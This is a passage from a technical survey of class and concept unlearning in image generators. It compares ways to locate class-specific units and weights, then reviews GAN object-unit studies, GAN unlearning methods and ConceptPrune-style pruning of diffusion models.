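Another option is to ask whether the unit is active where the object appears. A segmentation network marks the region $s_c(x)$ of the picture that shows class $c$. The engineer enlarges the unit's feature map $r_i$ to the size of the picture, takes the region where it exceeds a threshold $t$, and computes the overlap of the two regions divided by their union:

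$$\mathrm{IoU}_{i,c}=\frac{\mathbb{E}\,|\{r_i>t\}\cap s_c(x)|}{\mathbb{E}\,|\{r_i>t\}\cup s_c(x)|}.$$

Bau and colleagues use this measure to find candidate units, but they warn that a unit can closely match an object without causing it to appear. The measure also works only for classes that occupy a particular part of the image, which a painter's style does not.

The causal definition deletes the component and counts what disappears:

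$$\Delta_i(c)=\Pr[\,c\text{ appears}\mid\text{prompt }c\,]-\Pr[\,c\text{ appears}\mid\text{prompt }c,\ i\text{ deleted}\,].$$

Deleting components and measuring the effect is the most convincing of the five tests, but it requires by far the most computation. Testing 1,000 units on ten classes, with 100 pictures per class and 50 steps of two network passes each, takes 100 million passes. *Unveiling Concept Attribution in Diffusion Models* (Nguyen, Phan and Doan, 2024) therefore estimates the effect of deleting a weight connection $w_i$ as $w_i\,\partial J/\partial w_i$, where $J$ measures how strongly the model generates the concept. One forward and one backward pass give an estimate for every weight. In 1,000 trials that each deleted a small random set of weights from Stable Diffusion 1.4, the estimates correlated well with the real changes.

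This score also has a sign, which matters because some weights suppress a concept. When Nguyen and colleagues deleted the weights with the most negative scores for "cassette player", the share of recognisable cassette players rose from 7.2% to 27.6%. TV is symmetric, so it could give such a weight a high score, and deleting that weight to erase the class would make the class appear more often.

A fourth definition compares a component's importance under two prompts:

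$$I_i(c)-I_i(c_0),\qquad I_i=|w_i|\,\lVert h_i\rVert .$$

Here $h_i$ is the activation that weight $w_i$ multiplies, and $c_0$ is a base prompt, such as "a photo". *ConceptPrune* (2024) selects weights using this kind of comparison. The result depends on the base prompt, which has to describe everything about the picture except the concept.

The last definition uses gradients. With $\ell$ for the training loss on one example, it compares the mean squared gradient on the forget set with that on the retain set:

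$$G_i=\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\,(\partial\ell/\partial w_i)^2}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\,(\partial\ell/\partial w_i)^2+\delta}.$$

The small constant $\delta$ prevents division by zero. *MMUnlearner* (2025), a method for language models that also take images as input, builds its mask by thresholding such a ratio.

*Unified Gradient-Based Machine Unlearning with Remain Geometry Enhancement* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) gives a theoretical argument for this form. It derives the small change to the weights that brings the model's output closest to that of a retrained model. The solution multiplies the forgetting gradient by a matrix $H_f H_r^{-1}$, where $H_f$ and $H_r$ contain the second derivatives of the loss on the forget and retain sets. The first factor enlarges changes that matter for forgetting, and the second shrinks changes that would harm performance on the retain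 set. If one ignores interactions between weights and approximates the second derivatives by squared gradients, this matrix reduces to the ratio above. Strictly, both matrices should be computed at the retrained model's weights, which the engineer does not have.

The denominator is essential because a mask based on the forget-set gradient alone may not be class-specific. In *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*, Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026) found that such masks overlapped heavily between classes in ResNet-18 classifiers. On CIFAR-10, about 92% of the squared gradient was in the last layers, so a large gradient may reflect how close a weight is to the output more than its relevance to the class. Nobody has shown that a generator's gradients are distributed in the same way, but the risk is similar.

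### Necessity and specificity

Whatever the score, the components it selects should pass two tests. Let $S$ be the selected set, $p_\theta(x\mid c)$ the distribution of images the original model generates for class $c$, and $p_{\theta\setminus S}(x\mid c)$ the distribution after deleting $S$.

*Necessity* means that the class stops appearing:

$$\Pr_{x\sim p_{\theta\setminus S}(\cdot\mid c)}[\,x\text{ shows }c\,]\approx 0 .$$

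*Specificity* means that the outputs for every other class $c'$ keep their distribution:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(x\mid c')\,\big\|\,p_{\theta\setminus S}(x\mid c')\big)\approx 0 .$$

*Efficient Fine-Tuning and Concept Suppression for Pruned Diffusion Models* (Shirkavand, Yu and colleagues, 2024) states the second requirement in this form. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\log(p_\theta/p_{\theta\setminus S})$ over images from the original model. It becomes large if the edited model almost never generates something that the original generated often.

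Unchanged accuracy on the other classes would do as a specificity test for a classifier, but not for a generator. Suppose the original model draws grey and white wolves equally often, and the edited one draws 99% grey. A classifier still labels every picture a wolf, so preserving accuracy is unchanged, but the divergence, counting only the colour, is $0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.99}+0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.01}\approx1.6$.

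Nguyen and colleagues combine both tests in one hypothesis. They propose that knowledge of a concept is localised in a small number of components, and that removing them stops the model from generating the concept without affecting others. For each of the ten Imagenette classes in turn, they deleted 0.1% of the components they had scored in Stable Diffusion's U-Net. A classifier then recognised the erased class in at most 4.4% of pictures. Accuracy on the other nine classes fell by between 3 points (when "golf ball" was erased) and 14 points (when "garbage truck" was erased). They take this as confirmation, but the results support only the necessity half well, because a loss of 14 points is hard to describe as leaving other concepts unaffected. They also found that removing Rembrandt's style could change Caravaggio's, and suggest that some components contribute to several concepts.

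Testing necessity by deleting a component and checking whether the class disappears can also mislead. The unedited model drew a recognisable cassette player only 7.2% of the time, so a low figure after the edit proves little for that class. Deletion can also break a picture for reasons unrelated to the class. *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* warns that setting weights to zero pushes later activations outside the range the network normally produces. If a unit's activation is usually close to 5, zero is an unusual input for the layers that follow. An engineer can check for this by deleting equally active units at random and seeing whether the class survives.

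### A generator with three units

Suppose a generator has three labels, dog, wolf and truck, which users request equally often. The units considered here are either on (1) or off (0) at each position in the picture. Other parts of the network draw the background and the trucks.

- Unit A is on wherever a dog will be and off for wolves and trucks. It feeds a channel that later layers ignore.
- Unit B is on wherever an animal will be, for dogs and wolves alike. It draws a furry body with a wolf's head.
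- Unit C is on for dogs only, over the head, which covers a quarter of the animal. It turns the wolf's head into a dog's.

Deleting A changes nothing, so A is not necessary. Deleting B makes the model draw an empty landscape when asked for either animal, so B is necessary but not specific. Deleting C makes the model draw a wolf when asked for a dog and doesn't affect the other classes, so only C is specific to dogs.

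The table gives each unit's score for "dog". We assume that dogs and wolves are the same size, all outgoing weights are 1, and a unit that covers the whole animal has importance 1. For the gradients, we also assume that training leaves an independent error of equal size at every position. A unit's mean squared gradient is then the area where it is on, if later layers use it. We set $\delta$ to 0.05.

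| Definition | A (no effect) | B (shared) | C (specific) | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation distributions (TV) | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | A = C > B |
| Spatial match (IoU) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | A > B > C |
| Effect of deletion | 0 | 1 | 1 | B = C > A |
| Importance, base prompt "truck" | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | A = B > C |
| Importance, base prompt "wolf" | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | A > C > B |
| Gradient ratio | 0 | 1.8 | 5 | C > B > A |

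The definitions that rely on activations all rank A first or tied for first, because A's activations don't show that later layers ignore it. Spatial match ranks C last because C draws only part of the dog. The importance score depends heavily on the base prompt. The shared unit B looks like a dog unit when the base prompt is "truck" but scores zero when it is "wolf".

Deletion rules out A, but it can't distinguish B from C by the effect on dogs alone. The effect on wolves is 1 for B and 0 for C, so measuring that too shows that C is the one specific to dogs. The gradient ratio finds C without generating any pictures, but only because it also uses the retain set. On the forget set alone, B would rank first, because its squared gradient is 1 and C's is 0.25.

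### Two units, either of which is enough

Suppose the generator also has a copy of C, called C′, and the next layer caps the sum of the two at 1. Either unit can produce the dog's head on its own, so deleting only one has no effect. Both gradients are zero because the sum is 2, and a small change to either unit leaves the sum above the cap. C therefore gets the same result as the useless unit A on both measures, even though deleting C and C′ together removes every dog.

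Testing every pair for redundancy takes a lot of computation. A layer of 512 units has 130,816 pairs, and redundancy may involve more than two units. *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* instead deletes random subsets, 5% or 10% of all components at a time, and fits a linear regression that predicts the output from which components remain. Suppose that each component is deleted with probability $\alpha$. The dog always appears when C is present, but when C is deleted it appears only if C′ survives, which has probability $1-\alpha$. The regression therefore gives C a score of $1-(1-\alpha)=\alpha$, or 0.1 when $\alpha$ is 10%, which is small but higher than A's score of zero. Detecting such small effects takes many trials. The paper used between 50,000 and 200,000 deletions for image classifiers, and in a diffusion model each deletion would require generating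 an image.

Forcing a unit on is a check that takes less work. Turning on unit C in a picture of a wolf produces a dog, while turning on unit A does nothing. Bau and colleagues combine the two interventions in GANs by measuring how much of the class appears with the units on and subtracting how much appears with them off.

Generators seem to have redundant units. In a generator of kitchen images, Bau and colleagues found a unit whose peak activation predicts with 78.2% accuracy whether the image will contain a large window. But the generator often produced large windows while this unit was inactive, so other units can probably produce them too.

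### Directions instead of units

A generator may have no class-specific units and instead represent a class as a pattern across many units. Suppose that two units have activations $h=(1,1)$ for dogs, $(1,-1)$ for wolves and $(-1,1)$ for trucks. Both units are active for every class, so deleting either one affects all three. But the direction $v=(1,1)/\sqrt2$ is specific to dogs, because its dot product with $h$ is $\sqrt2$ for dogs and 0 for wolves and trucks. Replacing $h$ with $h-(v\cdot h)v$ sets the dog activations to $(0,0)$ and leaves the others unchanged.

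If a layer has at least as many units as there are classes, and the classes' average activations are linearly independent, there is always a direction along which the average activation is zero for every class but one. With ten classes and 512 units, we learn almost nothing from its existence about how the network draws a dog. Directions therefore have to pass the same necessity and specificity tests as units. Removing a direction also doesn't shrink the layer, so it saves no computation. Sparse autoencoders search for directions without a list of classes by rewriting a layer's activations as a few active features out of many.

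*Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) offers some evidence that the direction of weight vectors matters more than their size. Rotating all the weight vectors in the cross-attention matrices together by a small amount clearly changed what the model drew for "cat", while rotating each vector independently damaged the whole picture. This suggests that concepts depend on the relationships between the vectors, but it does not show that "cat" has its own direction.

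In *CoreUnlearn*, Zhao, Zhang and Yin (2026) divide up the model's prediction instead of the network. They take the difference between the predictions with and without the concept's prompt and train a small network to split it into four parts, according to whether each part changes with the random noise and with the text. Then they fine-tune the model to alter the part that depends on the text but not on the noise. On the Imagenette classes, recognition of the erased class fell from 90.5% to 9.4%, while accuracy on the other classes fell only to 87.8%.

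### What the model should draw instead

A classifier that has forgotten airplanes simply picks another label from its list. A generator has to draw something, and someone has to decide what. *SELECT* (2025) gives a general form for methods that redirect an erased concept $c_t$ to a chosen replacement $a$, called the *anchor*:

$$\min_{\Delta}\;D\big(f_{W+\Delta}(c_t),f_W(a)\big)+\lambda\,D\big(f_{W+\Delta}(C_r),f_W(C_r)\big).$$

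Here $W$ are the original weights, $\Delta$ is the change to them, $f$ is the model's behaviour, $D$ measures how far two behaviours differ, and $C_r$ stands for all other concepts. The second term tests specificity. The first term is stricter than a necessity test, because it also specifies what replaces the class.

The anchor can be a related concept. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026) lets the user choose it and replaces Grumpy Cat with "cat", R2D2 with "robot" and celebrities with "person". *Differential Vector Erasure* (2026) instructs a language model to choose the immediate parent category or, if none is clear, something plainly different from the target. Another common anchor is the empty prompt, which makes a request for the erased class produce whatever the model generates without a prompt.

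*Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Bui, Vu and colleagues, 2025) compared these options on 25 ImageNet concepts in five groups, with 500 pictures for each concept. Redirecting "English springer", a breed of spaniel, to the empty prompt removed it completely but also damaged the other four dog breeds. Most concepts outside the group hardly changed. Unrelated anchors did about as much damage as the empty prompt. A synonym did the least damage but often failed to erase the concept. In all five groups, a close relative, such as "Clumber spaniel" for "English springer" or "moving van" for "garbage truck", preserved the other concepts best. So the rule of preferring the parent category may not be best. The places to look for failures of specificity are the nearest neighbours of the erased class and the concepts that the model already generated badly, which got worse whichever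 concept was erased.

The remaining option is for the model to produce noise. *Machine Unlearning for Image-to-Image Generative Models* (2024) studies models that fill in a missing part of a picture. After editing, these models fill pictures from the forget set with random noise. This makes the forgetting obvious, but a model trained without the class would not normally produce noise, so Fan and colleagues treat noisy pictures as a possible sign of over-forgetting.

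Deleting components gives the engineer less control than fine-tuning over what replaces the erased class. In the three-unit generator, deleting B turns dogs into empty landscapes and deleting C turns them into wolves. The scoring rule can still influence the replacement. Nguyen and colleagues erase a concept by scoring each weight on how much it contributes to the gap between the model's prediction for the concept and its prediction for a base prompt. Deleting the top-scoring weights closes that gap, so if the base prompt is empty, the model's output for the concept moves towards unconditional pictures.

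### Image network or text encoder

A text-to-image model could hold its knowledge of a concept in the text encoder, the image network or both. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023) describes a test on Stable Diffusion that corrupts the prompt, restores one layer's original activations, and checks whether the right picture comes back. Many layers in the image network, a U-Net, could partly restore the picture, but the only layer in the text encoder that could was the first self-attention layer, at the last word of the subject. *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2024) reports no such single layer in SDXL or DeepFloyd, and links such a layer to models that use only CLIP's text encoder.

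An edit to the text encoder can pass both tests and still leave the image network able to draw the class. Anyone who has the model's files could swap the original encoder back in. A generator with a fixed list of classes typically stores one vector per label. Deleting the vector for "airplane" can't affect the other classes and would probably stop airplanes from appearing on request. But the filters that handle airplanes would still be there, as they are when a classifier's output label is blocked.

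*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani et al., 2025) distinguishes edits that steer a model away from a concept from edits that destroy its ability to generate the concept. UCE, one of the methods tested, changes only the cross-attention weights, through which the text influences the picture. A classifier recognised the erased concept in 4% of the edited model's pictures with ordinary prompts, and in 71% after a search for a new input vector that would bring it back. An engineer who wants to remove the ability itself should exclude label vectors, the text encoder and the cross-attention weights from the candidates, and run the necessity test with inputs other than the class's name.

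## Finding object units in GANs and removing classes from them

In 2018, Bau and colleagues looked for the units in GANs that generate particular objects and switched those units off. They used Progressive GANs, which are trained first on tiny images and then on larger ones. Each generator produced one kind of scene, such as churches, kitchens or conference rooms, and took no class label. The researchers therefore tried to remove objects within a scene, such as trees or chairs.

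### Matching units to objects

Bau and colleagues start their search with the overlap measure (IoU) defined earlier. They generate 1,000 pictures, mark the objects in each with a segmentation network that recognises 336 kinds, and compare every unit's enlarged feature map with every object's region. Each pair of unit and object has its own threshold for when the unit counts as active. Using a separate set of pictures, they choose the threshold that maximises the mutual information between the unit's active region and the object's region, divided by the joint entropy of the two.

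A perfect match would score 1. One of the paper's best examples, a unit in a dining-room generator that is active on tables of many shapes and colours, scores 0.34. Many units can match the same object. In one layer of that generator, 31 of 512 units match tables or table parts, and in a layer of a living-room generator, 65 of 512 match sofas.

They also showed people the regions where each of the 512 units in a layer of a living-room generator was most active, and asked them to describe the unit. At least half of the raters agreed on a word for 201 of the units, which leaves about 60% with no agreed meaning. The segmentation method gave 154 of the 201 a confident label, and raters accepted 149 of these labels, so the labels are reliable where they exist.

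### Switching units off and on

A unit can match an object without drawing it, so Bau and colleagues intervene on sets of units. To switch a set $U$ off, they set its activations to zero. To switch it on, they set each unit to a constant $k$, its average activation at places where the object appears. Let $s_c(x)$ be 1 at a pixel that shows object $c$ and 0 elsewhere. The *average causal effect* of $U$ on $c$ is

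$$\delta_{U\to c}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[s_c(x_{\text{on}})]-\mathbb{E}[s_c(x_{\text{off}})]}{\mathbb{E}[s_c(x)]} .$$

Suppose trees cover 10% of the average picture, 30% when the units are on and 4% when they are off. The effect is then $(0.30-0.04)/0.10=2.6$. Dividing by the object's normal area makes effects comparable between rare and common objects.

Nobody can test every set, because 512 units have about $4\times10^{35}$ subsets of 20. Bau and colleagues instead give each unit a number $\alpha_u$ between 0 and 1 that says how strongly to intervene on it. With $r$ for the layer's activations, $f$ for the later layers and $\odot$ for multiplication unit by unit, the two pictures become

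$$x_{\text{off}}=f\big((1-\alpha)\odot r\big),\qquad x_{\text{on}}=f\big(\alpha\odot k+(1-\alpha)\odot r\big).$$

They then use gradient descent to minimise $-\delta_{\alpha\to c}+\lambda\lVert\alpha\rVert_2$, where the second term keeps the intervention small. Each $\alpha_u$ starts at the unit's IoU divided by the highest IoU in the layer. Most positions in a picture contain no information about a rare object, so half of the training positions are where the object is present and half are where it would appear if every unit were set to $k$. They keep only the 20 units with the largest final $\alpha_u$.

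Including the "on" picture helps with redundant units such as C and C′ in the earlier example. But the objective measures only pixels of the target object, so a set of units that also damaged the walls would score just as well. The engineer has to check specificity separately.

### Which objects disappear

In generated images of conference rooms, switching off 20 of 512 units removed most of the pixels showing people, curtains or windows, with a different set of 20 for each. Tables and chairs became smaller and sparser but rarely disappeared. Windows were as hard to remove from bedrooms as chairs were from conference rooms, and in some scenes the generator replaced windows with similar-looking objects such as paintings.

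Bau and colleagues suggest that an object is easy to remove when the training pictures show similar scenes both with and without it. Conference rooms, for example, may or may not have curtains but nearly always have chairs, so curtains should be easier to remove. If this is right, erasing a whole class from a class-conditional generator should be hard, because every training picture labeled "dog" contains a dog.

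Bau and colleagues plot how much tree area disappears from church scenes as they switch off more units, comparing units chosen by causal effect with units chosen by IoU. They give no figures for the difference. In their 2020 follow-up, they ranked units by IoU alone. Switching off the 20 units that best matched trees removed 53.3% of the tree pixels across 10,000 church pictures. The buildings stayed as they were, and the generator filled in walls and windows that the trees had hidden.

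Switching units off can also repair pictures. In the 2018 work, Bau and colleagues took about ten minutes to pick out by eye 20 units that were most active in pictures with visible faults. Switching these off lowered the FID from 43.16 to 27.14, while switching off 20 random units left it at 43.17. They measured this on 10,000 pictures that strongly activated the faulty units, so the gain on ordinary pictures must be smaller. Since losing 20 random units hardly changes picture quality, general damage is also an unlikely explanation for curtains disappearing in the object-removal tests.

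The effect of switching units on depends on the surroundings. The same 20 door units produce a door of a suitable size and style on a building, but nothing in the sky or on a tree, because later layers suppress the signal there. A unit's score is therefore an average over contexts, and a unit that seems to have no effect may have one in pictures the engineer did not sample.

### Object units in a classifier and in a GAN

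The 2020 follow-up applies the same matching to a classifier, a VGG-16 that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. Its training used no object labels, yet many of its units match objects. The variety of objects is greatest in the last of its 13 convolutional layers, where units match 51 kinds of object and 22 kinds of object part. Two layers earlier, units match 28 kinds of object and 25 kinds of part.

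In a kitchen GAN with 15 convolutional layers, the number of units that match objects or parts peaks at the fifth layer, where 19 match objects and 41 match parts. The living-room GAN from 2018 follows the same pattern, with almost no object units in the first layer, many in layers 4 to 7, and units that match edges, materials and colours from layer 10 onwards. This makes sense because a classifier uses its evidence about objects at the end, while a generator has to determine which objects to draw before it can draw their surfaces. Murti and Bhattacharyya looked for class filters in the last layers of their classifiers, but in a GAN the middle layers are the better place to start.

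Bau and colleagues also removed units from the classifier, ranking them by how much removing each one alone lowered accuracy on a class. They measured accuracy at telling each class from all the others, where guessing gives 50%. For "ski resort", removing the top four units of the last convolutional layer, which respond to snow, mountains, trees and houses, lowered accuracy from 81.4% to 64.0%. Removing the top 20 lowered it to 53.5%. Across all 365 classes, removing each class's own top 20 units lowered average accuracy to 53.0%.

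This is weaker evidence for class-specific units than it seems, because removing the 20 ski-resort units also hurt other classes. Accuracy over all 365 classes fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%, but that is equivalent to losing almost five average classes completely, and ski resorts can account for only one of them. The units that matched objects best also tended to be important for many classes, as one would expect of a snow detector.

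### Parameters that belong to one class

Many GANs that take a class label have parameters that serve a single class by design. They are in the normalisation layers. Such a layer subtracts each channel's mean $\mu$, divides by its standard deviation $\sigma$, then multiplies by a scale $\gamma$ and adds a shift $\beta$. In the class-conditional version, which Shahbazi, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Conditional GAN Transfer with Knowledge Propagation across Classes*, describe, each class $y$ has its own scale and shift:

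$$f'=\gamma^{y}\,\frac{f-\mu}{\sigma}+\beta^{y}.$$

All classes share the filters. The label affects the picture only by making some channels stronger and others weaker.

BigGAN, a DeepMind generator that draws the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, uses a more compact version. *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (De Mitri, Wang and Huber, 2025) explains that BigGAN's layers share one vector per class and combine it with part of the random input. Each layer computes its scales and shifts from the result using matrices shared by all classes, so only the 128-number vector is specific to one class.

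Deleting these parameters, like deleting a label vector, does not affect the other classes, but it leaves the filters that generate the deleted class in place. In the version with separate scales and shifts, setting both to zero for a class zeroes the output of every normalised channel for that class. Nobody seems to have published a direct test of whether a class can be brought back after its scales and shifts are deleted.

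The closest evidence comes from Li, Mai and colleagues (2019), in *A cost-effective method for improving and re-purposing large, pre-trained GANs*. They froze BigGAN's weights and searched for new class vectors by following the gradient of a classifier's score for the target class. BigGAN's original vector for its "window screen" class produced only unrecognisable patterns. A new vector produced varied, recognisable window screens, so the shared filters could already generate them.

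The search also worked for 50 kinds of scene that were not among BigGAN's classes, such as hotel rooms and plazas. A scene classifier recognised 49% of the pictures, compared with 17% for pictures from the most similar ImageNet classes. The same type of classifier had guided the search, which may have inflated the 49% figure, but FID also improved, from 53.15 to 41.25. Finding five vectors for a class took at most an hour on one GPU and cost about three dollars.

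The search for "window screen" started near the average of all 1,000 class vectors and did not need a working vector for the class. Someone with an edited BigGAN and an ImageNet classifier could therefore probably recover a deleted class in the same way. The remaining classes may also help recover it. Shahbazi and colleagues add new classes to a trained GAN by giving each one a weighted sum of the old classes' scales and shifts, plus a small correction. Related classes have similar parameters, according to *Image Generation From Small Datasets via Batch Statistics Adaptation* (2019), which plots them for another GAN trained on ImageNet. The parameters of other dog breeds would therefore be a good starting point for rebuilding a deleted breed.

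### Channels that a class switches on

The scales and shifts also show which shared channels a class relies on, and an engineer could delete those channels instead. He, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting Class Conditional GANs with Channel Awareness*, studied this in BigGAN. After normalisation, BigGAN sets negative values to zero. If $\gamma$ is positive, a normalised value $x$ survives only if $\gamma x+\beta>0$, which means that it must exceed the cut-off

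$$t=-\frac{\beta}{\gamma}.$$

Because $x$ has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, if its values follow a bell curve, a cut-off of $-1$ lets through about 84% of them and a cut-off of 2 about 2%. He and colleagues average $t$ over many random inputs and reverse the sign to get the channel's "awareness" of the class. They don't need any pictures for this calculation, because $t$ depends only on the class vector and the random input.

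Zeroing the channels with the highest awareness scores removed a Japanese spaniel's fur, a mushroom's stem and a castle's structure. Zeroing the lowest-scoring channels changed almost nothing, and zeroing random channels had an intermediate effect. A second test zeroed single channels and measured how far an ImageNet classifier's score for the class dropped. The correlation between this drop and the awareness score averaged 0.50 over the 1,000 classes. The drops were smoothed before the correlation was computed, so awareness predicts the effect of zeroing an individual channel less well than 0.50 suggests.

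The top 100 channels for a car hardly overlap with those for a dog or a bird, but similar classes share several. A channel that controls the water in pictures of speedboats also changes the water around promontories, but not animals. He et al. found no channel that was among the top ten of its layer for all 1,000 classes. This is a weak test of specificity, because the 1,000 lists have 10,000 places in total, so the average channel in a layer of 1,536 must appear on six or seven of them.

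He and colleagues used the channels to edit pictures and blend classes. They did not try to unlearn a class, and they report no figures for how zeroing a class's top channels affects neighbouring classes.

### Unlearning by further training

Most methods for making GANs forget train the whole network further, without looking for the parts responsible for what it should forget. *Generative Adversarial Networks Unlearning* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) describes one such method, *cascaded unlearning*. For each picture to be forgotten, the method searches for the random input that makes the generator reproduce it. It then trains the generator to produce a substitute from that input, such as the average picture of the class or of the most similar other class, while training the discriminator to give the forgotten pictures a low score. These steps alternate with ordinary training on pictures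 that should be kept, or on pictures from the original generator if no others are available.

Sun and colleagues applied this to horses in a StyleGAN2 model trained on CIFAR-10. The FID between the generated and real pictures of horses rose from 12.47 to 152.02, while the FID for the other classes rose from 5.60 to 10.87. The rise for horses is weak evidence of how well the method can forget, because they had chosen to stop once the FID passed 150. They report that the method is up to 284 times faster than retraining. But erasing the horses took nearly ten hours, compared with about eight minutes for forgetting 64 individual pictures, so the largest speedups presumably apply to small sets.

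In *Adapt then Unlearn*, Tiwary, Guha and colleagues (2023) need no training data. They generate 1,000 pictures and have a classifier, standing in for a user, mark the unwanted ones. They train a copy of the GAN, with weights $\theta_N$, on the unwanted pictures until it generates only pictures of that kind. Then they train the original GAN on the acceptable pictures, with a penalty $\exp(-\alpha\lVert\theta-\theta_N\rVert^2)$ that pushes its weights $\theta$ away from $\theta_N$. The table shows their results for removing cats from a StyleGAN2 that generates the faces of cats, dogs and wild animals. The original model had an FID of 8.1.

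| Method | Fall in number of cats | FID to real pictures without cats | FID to retrained GAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining without cats | 93.4% | 12.5 | |
| Adapt then Unlearn | 95.8% | 16.5 | 8.2 |
| Training on acceptable pictures only (EWC) | 90.6% | 15.3 | 8.3 |
| Moving the weights directly away from $\theta_N$ | 90.6% | 45.9 | 38.9 |
| Training the last layers only (CF-k) | 15.7% | 42.9 | 37.3 |

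Even the retrained GAN seems to generate some cats, perhaps because the wild animals include lions and tigers. Most of the forgetting comes from training on acceptable pictures. EWC, which also discourages changes to the weights that matter most, does nearly as well as the full method and has a slightly lower FID.

CF-k, in the last row, comes from work on classifiers and trains only the last few layers. It left about 84% of the cats. Tiwary and colleagues conclude that unlearning methods for classifiers do not suit generators. The position of the object units may explain why. If a GAN's middle layers determine which objects appear, training the last layers mostly changes surfaces and colours.

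*Data Redaction from Pre-trained GANs* (2022) offers three algorithms, which differ in how the user describes the unwanted pictures. They work only for GANs without class labels. Tiwary and colleagues compared one of them with cascaded unlearning and their own method on a small, older type of GAN that draws handwritten digits:

| Method | Fall in number of 1s | Fall in number of 4s | Fall in number of 8s | FID to retrained GAN |
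|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascaded unlearning | 96.1% | 95.5% | 97.3% | 10.1–11.6 |
| Data redaction | 98.1% | 97.7% | 96.5% | 8.7–10.1 |
| Adapt then Unlearn | 98.8% | 99.2% | 98.7% | 6.3–7.7 |

All three methods remove nearly every unwanted digit. They differ more in how closely the result resembles a retrained model.

Work from 2025 and 2026 still removes classes by training instead of locating the units responsible. In *Discriminator-Guided Unlearning* (December 2025), Lee, Kim and colleagues train a discriminator to treat real cats mostly as fakes, then use it to steer the original generator away from cats. On CIFAR-10, the FID for cats rose from 123 to 421, while for the other nine classes it stayed at about 83. They count the higher figure as better forgetting, but a GAN they retrained without cats scored 126, so their edited model is much further from the retrained one than the original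 was. The edited model produces noise when asked for a cat. They report 22 minutes for the edit and 3.4 hours for retraining. The 22 minutes leave out the first stage, in which they train a new GAN from scratch for as many epochs as the retrained model, and which has to be complete before a request to forget arrives.

*LEGATO* (2026) fine-tunes a face generator to forget a single person, so that the internal code for that person's photograph produces someone else. The method is tested on other photographs of the same person. *Unlearning for One-Step Generative Models via Unbalanced Optimal Transport* (2026) updates a newer type of generator that, like a GAN, produces an image in one pass. It makes the model forget goldfish without access to the retained data, and uses 36 other aquatic classes as the close neighbours. According to *Data Unlearning via Inverse Distillation* (2026), only a few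 papers address class unlearning in one-step models.

### Why so few methods locate the class first

Sun and colleagues, Tiwary and colleagues, and Lee and colleagues all leave the deletion of object units out of their comparisons, so nobody knows how it would have performed against their methods. One likely reason is that the GANs in these studies are small. If retraining from scratch takes an afternoon, finding the right 20 units saves little time. Another reason may be that deleting units did not fully remove objects in the 2018 and 2020 results, where half the trees and most of the chairs remained.

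Removing a class also requires something to draw in its place. Sun and colleagues note that every random input to a GAN has to produce some picture, and that nearby inputs should produce similar ones. Removing a tree from a church scene meets this requirement because the generator already represents the building behind it. When a horse fills the whole picture, there may be little behind it to reveal. Further training can supply a replacement, and the discriminator checks at every step that it looks real.

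## Choosing weights to prune in diffusion models by comparing activations

Researchers who make GANs forget a class rarely locate it in the network first, but several groups have done so for diffusion models since 2024. They run the model with and without the class in the prompt, compare the activations, and zero the weights that respond most to the class. The edit needs no training and takes minutes. Chavhan, Li and Hospedales introduced the approach in *ConceptPrune*, posted in 2024 and published at ICLR in 2025.

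### How ConceptPrune selects connections

The method edits only the second weight matrix, $W$, of each feed-forward layer in Stable Diffusion's U-Net. The entry $W_{ij}$ is the weight from hidden neuron $j$ to output channel $i$. Stable Diffusion 1.5 has 16 of these layers, and their second matrices contain about 50 million of the U-Net's 860 million weights.

Chavhan and colleagues take their score from Wanda, a method for shrinking language models. For a set of prompts $P$, the importance of a connection is

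$$S_{ij}(P)=|W_{ij}|\,\lVert h_j(P)\rVert_2 ,$$

where $h_j(P)$ lists the activations of neuron $j$ at every image position for every prompt in the set. Wanda deletes the lowest-scoring connections in each row to make the model smaller. ConceptPrune deletes connections from the top of the ranking instead:

1. Write pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept. For a style, a pair might be "a cat in the style of Van Gogh" and "a cat". For an object, it might be "a parachute in a park" and "a park".
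2. Run the model for 50 steps on both prompts, starting from the same random noise, and record the activations.
3. At each step, flag a connection if its score with the concept is in the top $k$% of its row and is also higher than its score without the concept.
4. Join the masks of the first ten steps, so that a flag at any one of them is enough.
5. Set the flagged weights to zero and use the pruned model for all 50 steps.

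For styles and objects, $k$ is 2%. The example below uses 50% because its row has only four connections:

| | Connection 1 | Connection 2 | Connection 3 | Connection 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of weight | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Activation norm with the concept | 4 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Activation norm without it | 1 | 5.5 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Score with the concept | 2.0 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| Score without it | 0.5 | 1.1 | 2.5 | 0.1 |
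| In the top half of the row | yes | no | yes | no |
| Higher with the concept | yes | yes | no | no |

Only connection 1 passes both tests, so the method prunes it and keeps the rest. Connection 3 is as important as connection 1 when the concept is in the prompt, but it is even more important when the concept is absent.

Both scores include the same weight, so it cancels out of the second test. A connection passes that test if its hidden neuron is even slightly more active with the concept. If connection 2 had a weight of 0.5, its scores would be 3.0 and 2.75. It would rank first in its row and the method would prune it, although its neuron is only 9% more active with the concept. The method can therefore prune connections from neurons that are highly active regardless of the prompt.

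The score also doesn't depend on the sign of the weight, so it doesn't distinguish weights that help to draw a cassette player from weights that suppress cassette players. Nguyen and colleagues found such suppressing weights in Stable Diffusion 1.4.

### Results for one concept at a time

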